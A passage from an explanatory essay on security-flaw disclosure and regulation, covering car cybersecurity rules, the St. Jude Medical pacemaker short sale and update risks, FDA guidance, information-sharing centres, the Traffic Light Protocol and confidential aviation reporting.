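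Someone attacking the Jeep could have taken control away from its driver, while the thieves had to break into a parked car. This is a better distinction than criminality, which isn't enough to separate the cases because the Jeep attack would also have been a crime.

### The US copyright exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law generally bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Car software is copyrighted, so a researcher who breaks its encryption to look for flaws could be liable even if she never distributes a copy. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions.

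In October 2015, three months after the Jeep recall, the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research on cars, consumer devices and some medical devices, despite objections from car makers. The exemption took effect a year later, and in 2018 the Librarian extended it beyond those kinds of device. Researchers must obtain the device lawfully and use what they learn mainly to improve security. They must also avoid harming the public, so a demonstration on a busy highway would probably not qualify.

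The exemption does not override computer crime laws, contracts or confidentiality claims like Volkswagen's. In July 2026 agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued non-binding advice that companies should promise not to treat good-faith research as hacking, and should stop using agreements that ban researchers from ever publishing.

The next renewal is under way. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), petitions were due by 24 August and comments on renewals by 28 September. The current exemption lasts until October 2027, and the Librarian usually decides shortly before the old exemptions expire. In the last round, the Librarian renewed the security exemption but refused a separate one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI.

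### UN Regulation 155

The United States lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and relies heavily on recalls to fix defects. The EU, Japan and many other countries require approval before sale. UN Regulation 155, which came into force in 2021, added cybersecurity requirements to that approval. The EU applied it to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new cars in July 2024.

An approval authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, first examines the company's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers, watching for attacks and responding to them. The company receives a certificate valid for up to three years.

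The company then applies for approval of each vehicle type and must show that it has identified the important risks, protected the vehicle against them and tested the protection. An annex to the regulation lists common threats and countermeasures, and the authority or testing organisation checks a sample of the company's work by testing the vehicle itself. A good assessor would probably have asked why the Jeep's radio accepted commands from unauthorised senders.

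After approval, the company must report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the company's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the management certificate.

The approval file has two parts. The authority keeps the formal documents, which describe the vehicle type, its risk assessment and its protections. The company may keep supporting material, such as detailed test results, but must let the authority inspect it during approval. Both parts must remain available for ten years after production ends. Letting the company keep the supporting material limits what a thief could learn by breaking into the authority's records, but it makes later checks depend on the company's archive.

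The public can read the regulation, and the approval mark on a vehicle shows which country granted approval. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the risk assessment, the test results or the yearly reports. If an authority demands changes or withdraws a certificate, owners may never learn why, so a lack of well-known enforcement cases is weak evidence of how strict the authorities are. The clearest public effect has been on older models such as the petrol Macan, which Porsche stopped selling in the EU in 2024 because its electronics did not meet the new rules.

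UN Regulation 155 requires car makers to manage risks from suppliers, but their yearly reports may miss flaws that suppliers have not told them about. In July 2025, PCA Cyber Security, a company that tests vehicles, announced four flaws in Bluetooth software that Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda used in their entertainment systems. Volkswagen said an attacker would have to be within a few metres and could not reach the steering or brakes. PCA had told the software's supplier, OpenSynergy, in May 2024, and OpenSynergy had sent patches to its customers that September. But a fourth car maker, which PCA did not name, said OpenSynergy had never told it about the flaws.

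### What owners learn from each

| | US recall notice | Regulation 155 file |
|---|---|---|
| When the company writes it | After it or NHTSA decides that a recall is needed | Before the vehicle goes on sale |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The authority, its testing organisation and the company |
| What it covers | One flaw and its remedy | All the important risks the company has identified |
| What the owner can do | Get the repair | See only that the vehicle has approval |
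| Later information | Public repair counts | Confidential yearly reports |

A recall notice informs owners much better than Regulation 155 does. Chrysler's notice gave them a reason to install an update, and its repair counts showed whether the campaign was working. But a notice comes only after someone has found a flaw and treated it as a safety problem, which took 18 months in Chrysler's case. Regulation 155 might have brought the flaw to an authority's attention sooner, especially if an assessor had read the January 2014 test. The authority would then have had to push for a fix, because owners would have had no way of knowing they needed one.

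Car makers could help close this gap by publishing a short statement for each model of how long they will supply security updates, which serious flaws they have fixed and how many cars have the fixes. This would add to existing measures in Europe, where authorities can order recalls of dangerous vehicles and the EU posts alerts about them online. Publishing the whole approval file would be a poor alternative, since it would give attackers a list of each model's weak points and most owners would not read it.

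## Medical device flaws and the St. Jude Medical short sale

A doctor has to install a pacemaker's security updates, and a failed update can leave the patient needing surgery, whereas in a car it usually means another trip to the dealer. In August 2016, a security company and an investor published claims about flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart implants without first telling the manufacturer, and bet that its shares would fall. Patients were later offered an update that carried a small, known risk, although nobody had ever reported the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

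### The bet against St. Jude

St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company, made pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. Pacemakers correct a slow heartbeat with small electrical pulses, and defibrillators can also shock the heart back into rhythm. Many patients had a bedside transmitter called Merlin@home, which read the implant by radio and sent the data to their doctors. In April 2016, Abbott Laboratories agreed to buy St. Jude for $25 billion.

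MedSec, a healthcare security company, studied implants from the major manufacturers and thought St. Jude's security was far worse than its competitors'. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them (Fortune, 2016). Muddy Waters paid MedSec a licensing fee and promised it a percentage of any profits, according to NDTV.

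Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August. The version in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* describes two attacks, one that made an implant malfunction and one that drained its battery. Both relied on weaknesses in the transmitters, which anyone could buy second-hand for about $35. Muddy Waters predicted that St. Jude would have to recall products that brought in almost half of its revenue and stop selling them for at least two years. It left out technical details that would help attackers and gave a version of the report to two government agencies.

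The firm acknowledged that researchers normally tell the manufacturer first. It said it had not done so because it doubted that St. Jude would put patients before profits, given that serious flaws remained after the Department of Homeland Security investigated the company's devices in 2014.

St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed down 5%. The next day they rose 19 cents to close at $78.01 (Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, 2016). These figures imply a price of about $82 before the report, so someone who sold short then and bought back at the first day's close would have made about $4 a share before fees. Abbott's offer, worth about $85 a share, probably limited the fall.

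On 7 September St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation, accusing them of a "willful and malicious scheme" to manipulate the market. Lincoln Daily News noted that the defendants had strong free-speech defences. According to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, the two sides quietly settled in February 2018, so the case never produced a verdict on the report's accuracy.

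### Which claims held up

Five days after the report appeared, researchers at the University of Michigan challenged its evidence for the malfunction attack. Muddy Waters had published a screenshot of error messages from a defibrillator, but the Michigan team got the same messages from a healthy defibrillator whose wires were not connected to a heart. University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) quotes the team's leader, Kevin Fu, comparing the claim of an attack to blaming hackers for a keyboard that someone forgot to plug in. Fu called the report inconclusive, not false, and did not vouch for the security of St. Jude's devices.

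A different claim had much stronger support. That autumn, lawyers for Muddy Waters hired a team of specialists, including the cryptographer Matthew Green, to check MedSec's work. In *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, Green describes watching MedSec use a modified transmitter to make a defibrillator deliver shocks, which the team confirmed with a meter on the wires. In less than three hours, the team then modified a second transmitter and sent commands to the defibrillator from several feet away. Green was paid for his time, but the team published a technical report that both St. Jude's critics and its defenders could check.

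The implant accepted a command only if it came with the right 24-bit code. The roughly 16.8 million (2^24) possible codes might have been enough if each implant had used a fresh secret to calculate them. But the software on St. Jude's hospital programming machines contained everything needed to calculate a valid code for any implant. It also contained a universal code that an attacker could use on every patient, and St. Jude could not easily change it.

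The universal code was there for safety, since an emergency doctor may need to control an unfamiliar patient's implant immediately. Some manufacturers met this need by requiring a wand to be held within inches of the chest before the implant would accept radio commands. This lets a doctor control the implant without a password but forces an attacker to get very close to the patient.

Green also worried about someone attacking thousands of patients at once through St. Jude's network, but he stressed that this was hypothetical. In January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed a flaw that made remote interference more plausible. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with finding it. The Merlin@home transmitter and St. Jude's server did not check each other's identity, so a highly skilled attacker could get into the connection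 between them.

The FDA knew of no harm to patients and thought the devices' benefits outweighed the risk, according to Health Data Management's *FDA finds St. Jude Medical cardiac devices can be hacked*. RAPS, a regulatory affairs organisation, pointed out that the recall and sales halt predicted by Muddy Waters had not happened. The FDA later classed the software updates for the implants as recalls, but patients kept their devices and sales continued.

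| Equipment | Fix | Days after the report | How patients got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Full release on 9 January 2017 | 137 | Automatically |
| Pacemakers | Available from 29 August 2017 | 369 | At a clinic |
| Defibrillators | Approved on 11 April 2018 | 594 | At a clinic |

### Whether to update a pacemaker

The pacemaker update made the implant require authorisation from any device that tried to communicate with it. It covered about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. According to the FDA notice reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, the update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The notice also gives malfunction rates from the company's earlier updates. The last column below shows how many malfunctions to expect at those rates if every US patient had the update.

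| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The old software reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

A doctor can repair the first two problems fairly easily, especially after printing the settings beforehand, as the FDA advised. The 14 complete failures are the main concern. Nobody had a comparable figure for attacks, but it is possible to calculate how likely an attack would have to be for the update to be safer. Ignoring the lesser malfunctions, and assuming that the update blocks all attacks, a patient should have it if

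yearly chance of attack × years left in the device × harm from an attack > 0.003% × harm from a failed update

The next table uses invented figures for harm. In it, a failed update is as harmful as an attack if the patient depends on the pacemaker for every heartbeat and has the update at an ordinary clinic. It is a fifth as harmful if the patient's heart can manage alone for a while or doctors have temporary pacing equipment ready.

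| Patient | Years left in the device | The update is safer if the yearly chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the pacemaker | 8 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Depends on it, with temporary pacing ready | 8 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Depends on it, at an ordinary clinic | 8 | 1 in 267,000 |
| Depends on it, at an ordinary clinic | 0.5 | 1 in 17,000 |

The lack of known attacks helps only a little. If 465,000 people go a year without a known attack, the usual 95% upper limit on each person's yearly chance of being attacked is about 1 in 155,000. That limit is low enough to suggest that the patient in the last row should wait for a new pacemaker, but too high to show that the others don't need the update. Even this limit assumes that doctors would recognise an attack and that next year will be like last year, and a mass attack could make the second assumption false overnight.

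These differences explain why the FDA did not give all patients the same advice. It told doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit and to consider the pacemaker's age, the patient's wishes and how much the patient depended on the device. For dependent patients, it suggested doing the update at a clinic with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker available. It recommended against removing pacemakers as a precaution because surgery carries its own risks. In *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*, Zeitler and Kramer (2021) suggest starting this conversation before the device is implanted, and note that patients differ in how much they want to know.

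According to Healthcare Innovation's *FDA Safety Communication* (2018), the FDA gave firmer advice on defibrillators, recommending the 2018 update for all eligible patients. The update was worth installing even if nobody ever attacked a defibrillator, because it also made some of the devices vibrate if their batteries were draining too fast, a fault that could kill a patient who needed a shock.

### What happened after the updates

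By November 2019, doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports complications in 0.032% of cases, or about 130 patients, most of whom felt discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 needed more surgery. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but they are close to what patients could expect from the FDA's notice.

Only about a quarter of active devices had the update by then, but the transmitter fix had reached almost every transmitter in use. Some patients and doctors had probably carefully decided to wait. Others may have seen little reason to act when nobody had reported an attack.

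Delaying the software update carried another risk. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022), a press release from the publisher Elsevier, describes a case reported by Xiaoxiao Qian and colleagues. A woman's updated transmitter repeatedly connected to and disconnected from her defibrillator, which still had its old software. The defibrillator treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode, in which it shocked any heart rhythm above 146 beats a minute. She had a condition that sometimes raised her heart rate above 150, and she received two shocks that she almost certainly did not need.

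This was the first reported case, so the risk may be very small. But about three-quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same combination of new transmitter software and old implant software. The transmitter's security fix had created a hazard in the implant, and patients could not weigh that hazard in 2017 because nobody had told them about it.

### St. Jude's earlier warnings

The strongest evidence for Muddy Waters's distrust of St. Jude came eight months after the Muddy Waters report, in the FDA warning letter *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017). In an April 2014 assessment commissioned by St. Jude, outside security assessors had identified the universal code as a hazard that attackers could exploit. St. Jude had recorded the code as an emergency safety measure but never listed it as a hazard. It rated its remaining security risks as acceptable, although the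 assessors had found several of them inadequately controlled.

St. Jude had also handled a battery fault badly. Its supplier had found evidence that clusters of lithium were draining some batteries early, but St. Jude repeatedly recorded the cause as undetermined and left those cases out of its risk estimates. In November 2014 staff told managers and the company's medical advisers that the fault had caused no deaths. They did not mention a patient's death that St. Jude had finished investigating in August, though the supplier had again found lithium clusters in that case. The company kept distributing devices with these batteries until October 2016.

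Publishing the battery data would not have helped an attacker much, but keeping it secret prevented St. Jude's own advisers from seeing how serious an ordinary safety problem was. The FDA closed the case in *Abbott MARCS-CMS 519686* (2020) after Abbott appeared to have corrected the violations. The Justice Department (2021) announced that St. Jude would pay $27 million to settle allegations that it had sold defective heart devices. The settlement included no finding of liability.

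### Paying for disclosure with a short sale

Short selling can pay for research that nobody else would fund. A manufacturer may not want to pay outsiders to find expensive faults, and patients cannot easily organise to pay for the work themselves. A short seller also has a reason to look for the worst company in an industry and publicise its faults. In this case, a pilot release of the transmitter fix came 104 days after publication, while the 2014 assessment had been in St. Jude's files for more than two years.

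The threat of a short sale might also make other manufacturers take private reports more seriously. But the chance to profit from one discourages researchers from reporting privately. If MedSec had worked with St. Jude and announced the flaws together with a fix, the shares would probably have fallen much less. The investor therefore has a reason to avoid coordinated disclosure even when the manufacturer would cooperate.

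Short selling also makes alarming claims profitable, at least for a few days. A short seller who is badly wrong may lose money when the price recovers, which somewhat discourages fabrication. However, the biggest fall in St. Jude's shares came within hours, and the Michigan team needed five days to publish its criticism, so an investor could have taken the profit before anyone had checked the screenshot.

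Patients also had to act on the report before outsiders had checked it. Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist on MedSec's board, said he was telling his patients to unplug their transmitters. Thomas Crawford, a cardiologist on the Michigan team, advised patients to keep them plugged in, because home monitoring can alert doctors to trouble quickly and some studies had linked it to fewer deaths. An unplugged transmitter would also have missed the fix in January. Nayak may have believed that the risk was too high, but his patients had to decide whether to trust a doctor connected to a company that could profit from their alarm.

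Public pressure can also make a manufacturer hurry. The FDA complained that St. Jude released the transmitter fix before confirming that it had done all the checks its own procedures required, including checks that the change did not harm the device. Nobody has shown that fuller testing would have predicted the shocks reported in 2022, but the case illustrates why security engineers cannot simply demand the fastest possible patch for safety equipment.

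Muddy Waters was right to distrust St. Jude, but that did not make publishing without warning the best choice. MedSec could have reported the flaws to the company and the FDA at the same time, with a firm publication date. Patients could have relied on that deadline if St. Jude stalled, and someone independent would have had time to find the mistake about the error messages. But this would not have paid for MedSec's research. A regulator or an industry fund that wanted to replace short sellers would need to pay for such work.

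### The FDA's disclosure rules

In December 2016, four months after the short sale, the FDA published final guidance called *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. It had issued a draft that January, so the guidance was not simply a response to St. Jude. For a flaw that creates an unacceptable risk to patients, the guidance offers manufacturers a bargain. The FDA does not intend to enforce its usual requirement to report the correction if the manufacturer

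- knows of no serious injuries or deaths linked to the flaw
- tells users about it within 30 days of learning of it, with temporary protections and a plan for a fix
- fixes the flaw, tests the fix and distributes it within 60 days
- belongs to an organisation that shares security information and gives it what it told customers.

Under this timetable, St. Jude would have had to warn users by 24 September 2016 and distribute a fix by 24 October. Even the pilot release of the transmitter fix came more than six weeks after the second date, and the pacemaker fix came ten months after it. A manufacturer that misses these dates has not necessarily broken the law, but it must report the correction to the FDA as usual. The 30-day warning is useful even when a safe fix takes much longer, because doctors can start planning.

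Congress later made part of this compulsory. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since 29 March 2023, applies when a company asks to market a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. According to 24x7 Magazine, the company must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components. The law requires fixes in a "reasonable" time, with no equivalent of the 60-day limit. It doesn't apply to devices that were already on the market unless the company makes a new application, so many older implants aren't covered.

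The FDA's current premarket guidance dates from February 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as a minor revision that replaced the June 2025 version and matches the agency's new quality rules. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) says the guidance's recommendations are not binding and supplement the postmarket guidance. A manufacturer must therefore have a disclosure plan, but the 30- and 60-day steps are still voluntary.

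A warning also has to make clear what hospitals and patients should do. Healthcare and patient groups told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that they had trouble understanding federal notices about vulnerabilities. A January 2025 FDA notice about patient monitors made by the Chinese company Contec was fairly clear. The monitors had a backdoor that might let outsiders control them, and they sent patient data to an outside address. No patch existed. The FDA told users who needed remote monitoring to stop using the monitors, and everyone else to disconnect them from networks and use them only at the bedside.

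The US government called the hidden route a back door, but the security company Claroty soon argued that careless design was more likely than a deliberate plan. Hospitals could unplug the network cable in either case. Patients with implants rarely have such a simple precaution, because the radio link that exposes them to attackers may also be how their doctors learn that a battery is failing.

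## Sharing inside closed groups and confidential reporting

To qualify for the FDA's arrangement on device flaws, a manufacturer must belong to an organisation that shares security information. These organisations usually send warnings only to members, to try to keep the content from attackers. In aviation, confidential reporting protects the sender's identity instead. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, which publishes much of the content but hides who sent it.

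### What members send each other

A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged American industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Banks opened one the following year, and electricity companies, hospitals, airlines and car makers now have their own. Members, who typically pay a fee, send in malware samples, the network addresses intruders used and accounts of attempted break-ins. The centre's staff look for patterns and circulate warnings, usually without naming the victim.

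*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Chris Butera of CISA on the benefit of sharing: "one organization's detection is another's protection". Suppose the imaginary chemical plant finds that someone logged in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address. If it shares the address, a second plant can search its own records and may find the same intruder before any damage occurs.

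Members also have to trust whoever runs the centre. The electricity industry's ISAC belongs to NERC, the body that enforces reliability standards on power companies, so NERC keeps the ISAC's staff and records apart from its enforcement staff. Otherwise, a company that asked the ISAC for help with a break-in might be giving the enforcement staff evidence against it.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

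The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show recipients how widely they may share information. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, a British government body created it in 1999. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. Version 2.0 has four labels, one of which, amber, also has a stricter form (FIRST, 2022). The examples below come from the imaginary plant.

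| Label | Who else the recipient may tell | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody | An intruder is still inside the plant's network |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the same organisation who need to know | The controller has a flaw with no fix yet |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation and its clients who need to know | The intruder used these network addresses |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | The intruder came in through a contractor's account |
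| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Overrides should have a time limit |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires the source to make sure that recipients understand the labels, and allows the source to add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission. This can be awkward in an emergency, because an engineer who hears a warning labelled TLP:RED in a meeting can't repeat it, without that permission, to the technician who needs to disconnect the controller.

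Traffic Light Protocol labels rely on trust, since they don't encrypt a file or carry a penalty for leaking it. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* notes that they don't override public-records laws either. A company that sends a document labeled red to a government agency therefore needs a separate legal exemption to keep the public from obtaining it through a records request.

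### Leaks and outsiders

Information shared in closed groups can leak. In March 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows appeared on a Chinese website days after Microsoft released the fix. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data from his report in it. Microsoft had shared that data with security companies in a closed early-warning programme, and in May it expelled a Chinese member for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving demonstration code to members in countries with compulsory reporting rules like China's.

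The risk of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of a leak and a group of 500 has a 99% chance. A large ISAC can reasonably share advice that would do little harm if attackers saw it, but it is a poor place to share a working exploit.

A small group leaks less but leaves more people unprotected. A small refinery outside Dragos's circle of customers and partners, for example, learned about Triton only when the public did. Membership fees can also exclude the organisations with the weakest defences. The ISAC for American state and local governments lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and started charging for membership, which small towns can less easily afford than states.

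Researchers may be unwilling to promise secrecy, as Digital Bond was with ICS-CERT's portal. A researcher who does promise may learn about a flaw she could have found and published herself, and then have trouble proving that she did not break her promise.

### How much members contribute

A company that reports an attack pays for the staff time and legal advice, while most of the benefit goes to others. ISAC members are therefore tempted to read warnings without sending any. There are few public figures on how many members contribute, so the number of members is a poor measure of how much a group shares.

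The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of technical warning signs shared through an automated government service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a key federal agency stopped taking part. A service whose volume can fall that far depends on a few large contributors. The count also doesn't measure quality, since a thousand outdated addresses are less useful than one good description of a break-in.

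### US law on sharing and reporting

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of sharing information. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of an attack with each other or the federal government. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the act exempts the shared information from freedom of information requests and lets companies share it without losing legal privilege.

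The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that the government had received less information during the lapse. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. About a year after the expiry, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His alliance requires members to contribute, so they may well have kept sharing when members of other groups did not.

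The US cybersecurity information-sharing law has now lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the latest extension lasts only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Three dozen business groups want another ten years (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). The main obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only if it also bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with ISACs.

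Congress has also decided that voluntary reporting is not enough. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces this decision to major attacks such as the one that shut the Colonial Pipeline, an important US fuel line. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

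These duties have not started, because CISA must first issue a detailed rule. It proposed one in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a separate programme can protect their submissions from public disclosure.

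### A pilot's report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created because a warning known to one airline did not reach others. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 also descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

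The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but realised that pilots would not trust the agency that punished them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* says the FAA therefore asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA has received the reports since April 1976. It has the technical knowledge to understand them and cannot suspend a pilot's licence.

Suppose a pilot lands at Los Angeles in heavy rain and starts to taxi onto closed pavement because she sees the painted X marking it too late. She may have broken a rule. That evening she fills in a form on NASA's website, which has an identification strip at the top for her name and contact details.

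NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles confidential reports. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. One of them may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and returns the form's identification strip with a time stamp as a receipt. It later destroys the original report, so nobody can get the reporter's name from its files by breaking in or going to court.

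The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) makes two exceptions to confidentiality. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

The FAA may not use her report to punish her, but it could still hear about the mistake from a controller. If it does, she can produce the receipt. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if

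- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

NASA can now turn her report into an alert. It sent one in 2023 about markings at Los Angeles, and the airport replied that it would repaint and enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway. NASA keeps a basic record of every report but puts only selected ones in its public database. It also prints extracts in *Callback*, a free monthly newsletter, so a pilot in another country can learn from the mistake without knowing who made it.

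According to the FAA's guidance, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That record probably explains much of the scheme's success, but destroying the originals means investigators cannot ask the pilot what else she saw if a similar accident happens five years later.

### What voluntary reports can measure

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 every working day. By the end of that year it had received more than two million in total and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Alerts have become rarer relative to reports. From 2014 to 2023, NASA sent about one for every 600 reports, and a quarter of those alerts concerned the condition of airports.

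These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Monthly reports to the scheme rose from about 400 in its early days to 8,841 in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, mainly because the pandemic grounded many aircraft.

The protection from punishment also affects who reports. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude on a controller's radar has a strong reason to file within 10 days, while one who makes the same mistake unobserved has much less to gain. The database therefore probably overrepresents mistakes that others could detect. Each report is also one person's account, and that person may not know why the mistake happened.

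Fifty reports about a confusing runway sign show that the sign confuses people, because dozens of pilots are very unlikely to have invented the same problem. They do not show what fraction of pilots misread the sign. An engineer needs a complete count of landings and errors to calculate that, just as the plant's failure-rate table needs a complete count of failures.

NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. After the 2025 collision over Washington, journalists searching its public database found pilots' earlier accounts of close encounters with helicopters near Reagan National Airport. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* concludes that the FAA and the Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they controlled hazards there. Some of the hazards remain. Confidential reporting worked in this case,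 in that pilots described the danger, but the people who could move a helicopter route did not respond adequately.

### Britain's smaller scheme

Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) began in 1982. An independent charity runs it, and it now covers shipping as well as aviation. It receives hundreds of aviation reports a year, far fewer than NASA, so its staff can pursue individual cases. If the reporter agrees, they raise the problem with the airline or the regulator without giving the reporter's name. CHIRP then publishes selected reports, often with the company's reply and an expert panel's comments.

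CHIRP cannot offer immunity from penalties. This probably reduces the number of reports, but it also removes the incentive to file one only for protection against a penalty. A pilot may be more likely to use CHIRP for a problem that her employer has ignored, such as an exhausting roster. CHIRP is better placed than NASA to get an answer for an individual reporter, although NASA's larger collection is more useful for finding patterns across many airports.

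An October 2026 FAA order also protects certain safety information shared by industry groups (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). Like the limits on releasing cockpit recordings, the order is meant to keep people candid. Airlines also have a commercial interest in confidentiality, so the order will be more useful to the public if the groups publish what they learn.

### The telephone outage reports

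From the early 1990s, American telephone companies had to file public reports on large outages. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, analyzed two years of these reports in a study published in 1997. He found that human mistakes caused about half of the outages. Overloads caused only 6% of them but 44% of the lost service, measured by multiplying the number of customers affected by the minutes they were cut off. Vandalism accounted for about 1%. An engineer could conclude that preventing overloads might do more good than preventing a much larger number of small failures.

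In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, proposed requiring wireless networks to report outages too. The Department of Homeland Security objected that public reports would give terrorists a "virtual road map". Schneier argued in *Keeping Network Outages Secret* that attackers already knew that networks have vulnerable hubs, and that public reports forced companies to improve their service. The FCC sided with the department that August, extending the requirement but making the reports confidential. As a result, the public learned much less about outages, even though the regulator learned more.

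Customers could no longer compare companies, and outside researchers lost the data for studies like Kuhn's. The benefit to the public is less clear, because a company's name, the length of an outage and its general cause would rarely help a saboteur. The FCC could have withheld locations and cable routes and released the rest.

The FCC does publish reports on a few major failures, including one at AT&T in February 2024 that lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls. According to the report, AT&T had added a misconfigured piece of equipment to its network without having a second employee check the work. During hurricanes and other disasters, the FCC also publishes daily figures for each affected county, such as the share of mobile phone sites out of service. State and federal agencies can apply to see the confidential reports if they agree to keep them confidential.

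Engineers can learn about the worst failures from these releases, which also help people in a disaster area. But the releases don't show which company has the highest number of ordinary outages or whether the industry is improving. A researcher who studied only the famous failures would also miss any common mistake that usually causes a small outage and occasionally a large one.

### Getting a public lesson out of a closed group

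An ISAC could publish lessons much as NASA does, but removing names protects companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have missed a painted X in the rain, but if only three refineries in a country use a certain controller and one of them shut down in August, competitors will guess which one had the problem. The ISAC also has to consider what an attacker could learn, which is rarely a concern in a report about a taxiway marking.

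It can deal with both problems by changing the details and waiting. Suppose the imaginary plant discovers that an intruder caused a shutdown engineers had first blamed on a broken controller.

| What the plant tells the ISAC | What the ISAC could publish a year later |
|---|---|
| The plant's name and the date, 6 March | An intruder caused a shutdown at a chemical plant |
| The contractor whose account the intruder used | The intruder used a contractor's account that needed only a password |
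| The laboratory found no fault after staff disconnected the power | Disconnecting the power erased the evidence, so copy the controller's memory first |
| A copy of the malware and the flaw it used | The version of the software that fixes the flaw |

The ISAC should not wait a year to publish the advice about copying the memory. It could do so the same week without mentioning an incident, since the advice helps any plant with an unexplained shutdown and is of little use to an attacker. The full story can follow once the fix is available and the date is less revealing. It is still worth publishing then, because an account of a real failure may persuade a manager who ignored the general advice.

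Readers also need some idea of how common the problem is. The ISAC could say that it asked 200 plants to check their old shutdown records, 120 replied, and four found signs of an intruder. Those figures would identify nobody, and readers could see that the total may be higher than four because 80 plants had not answered.

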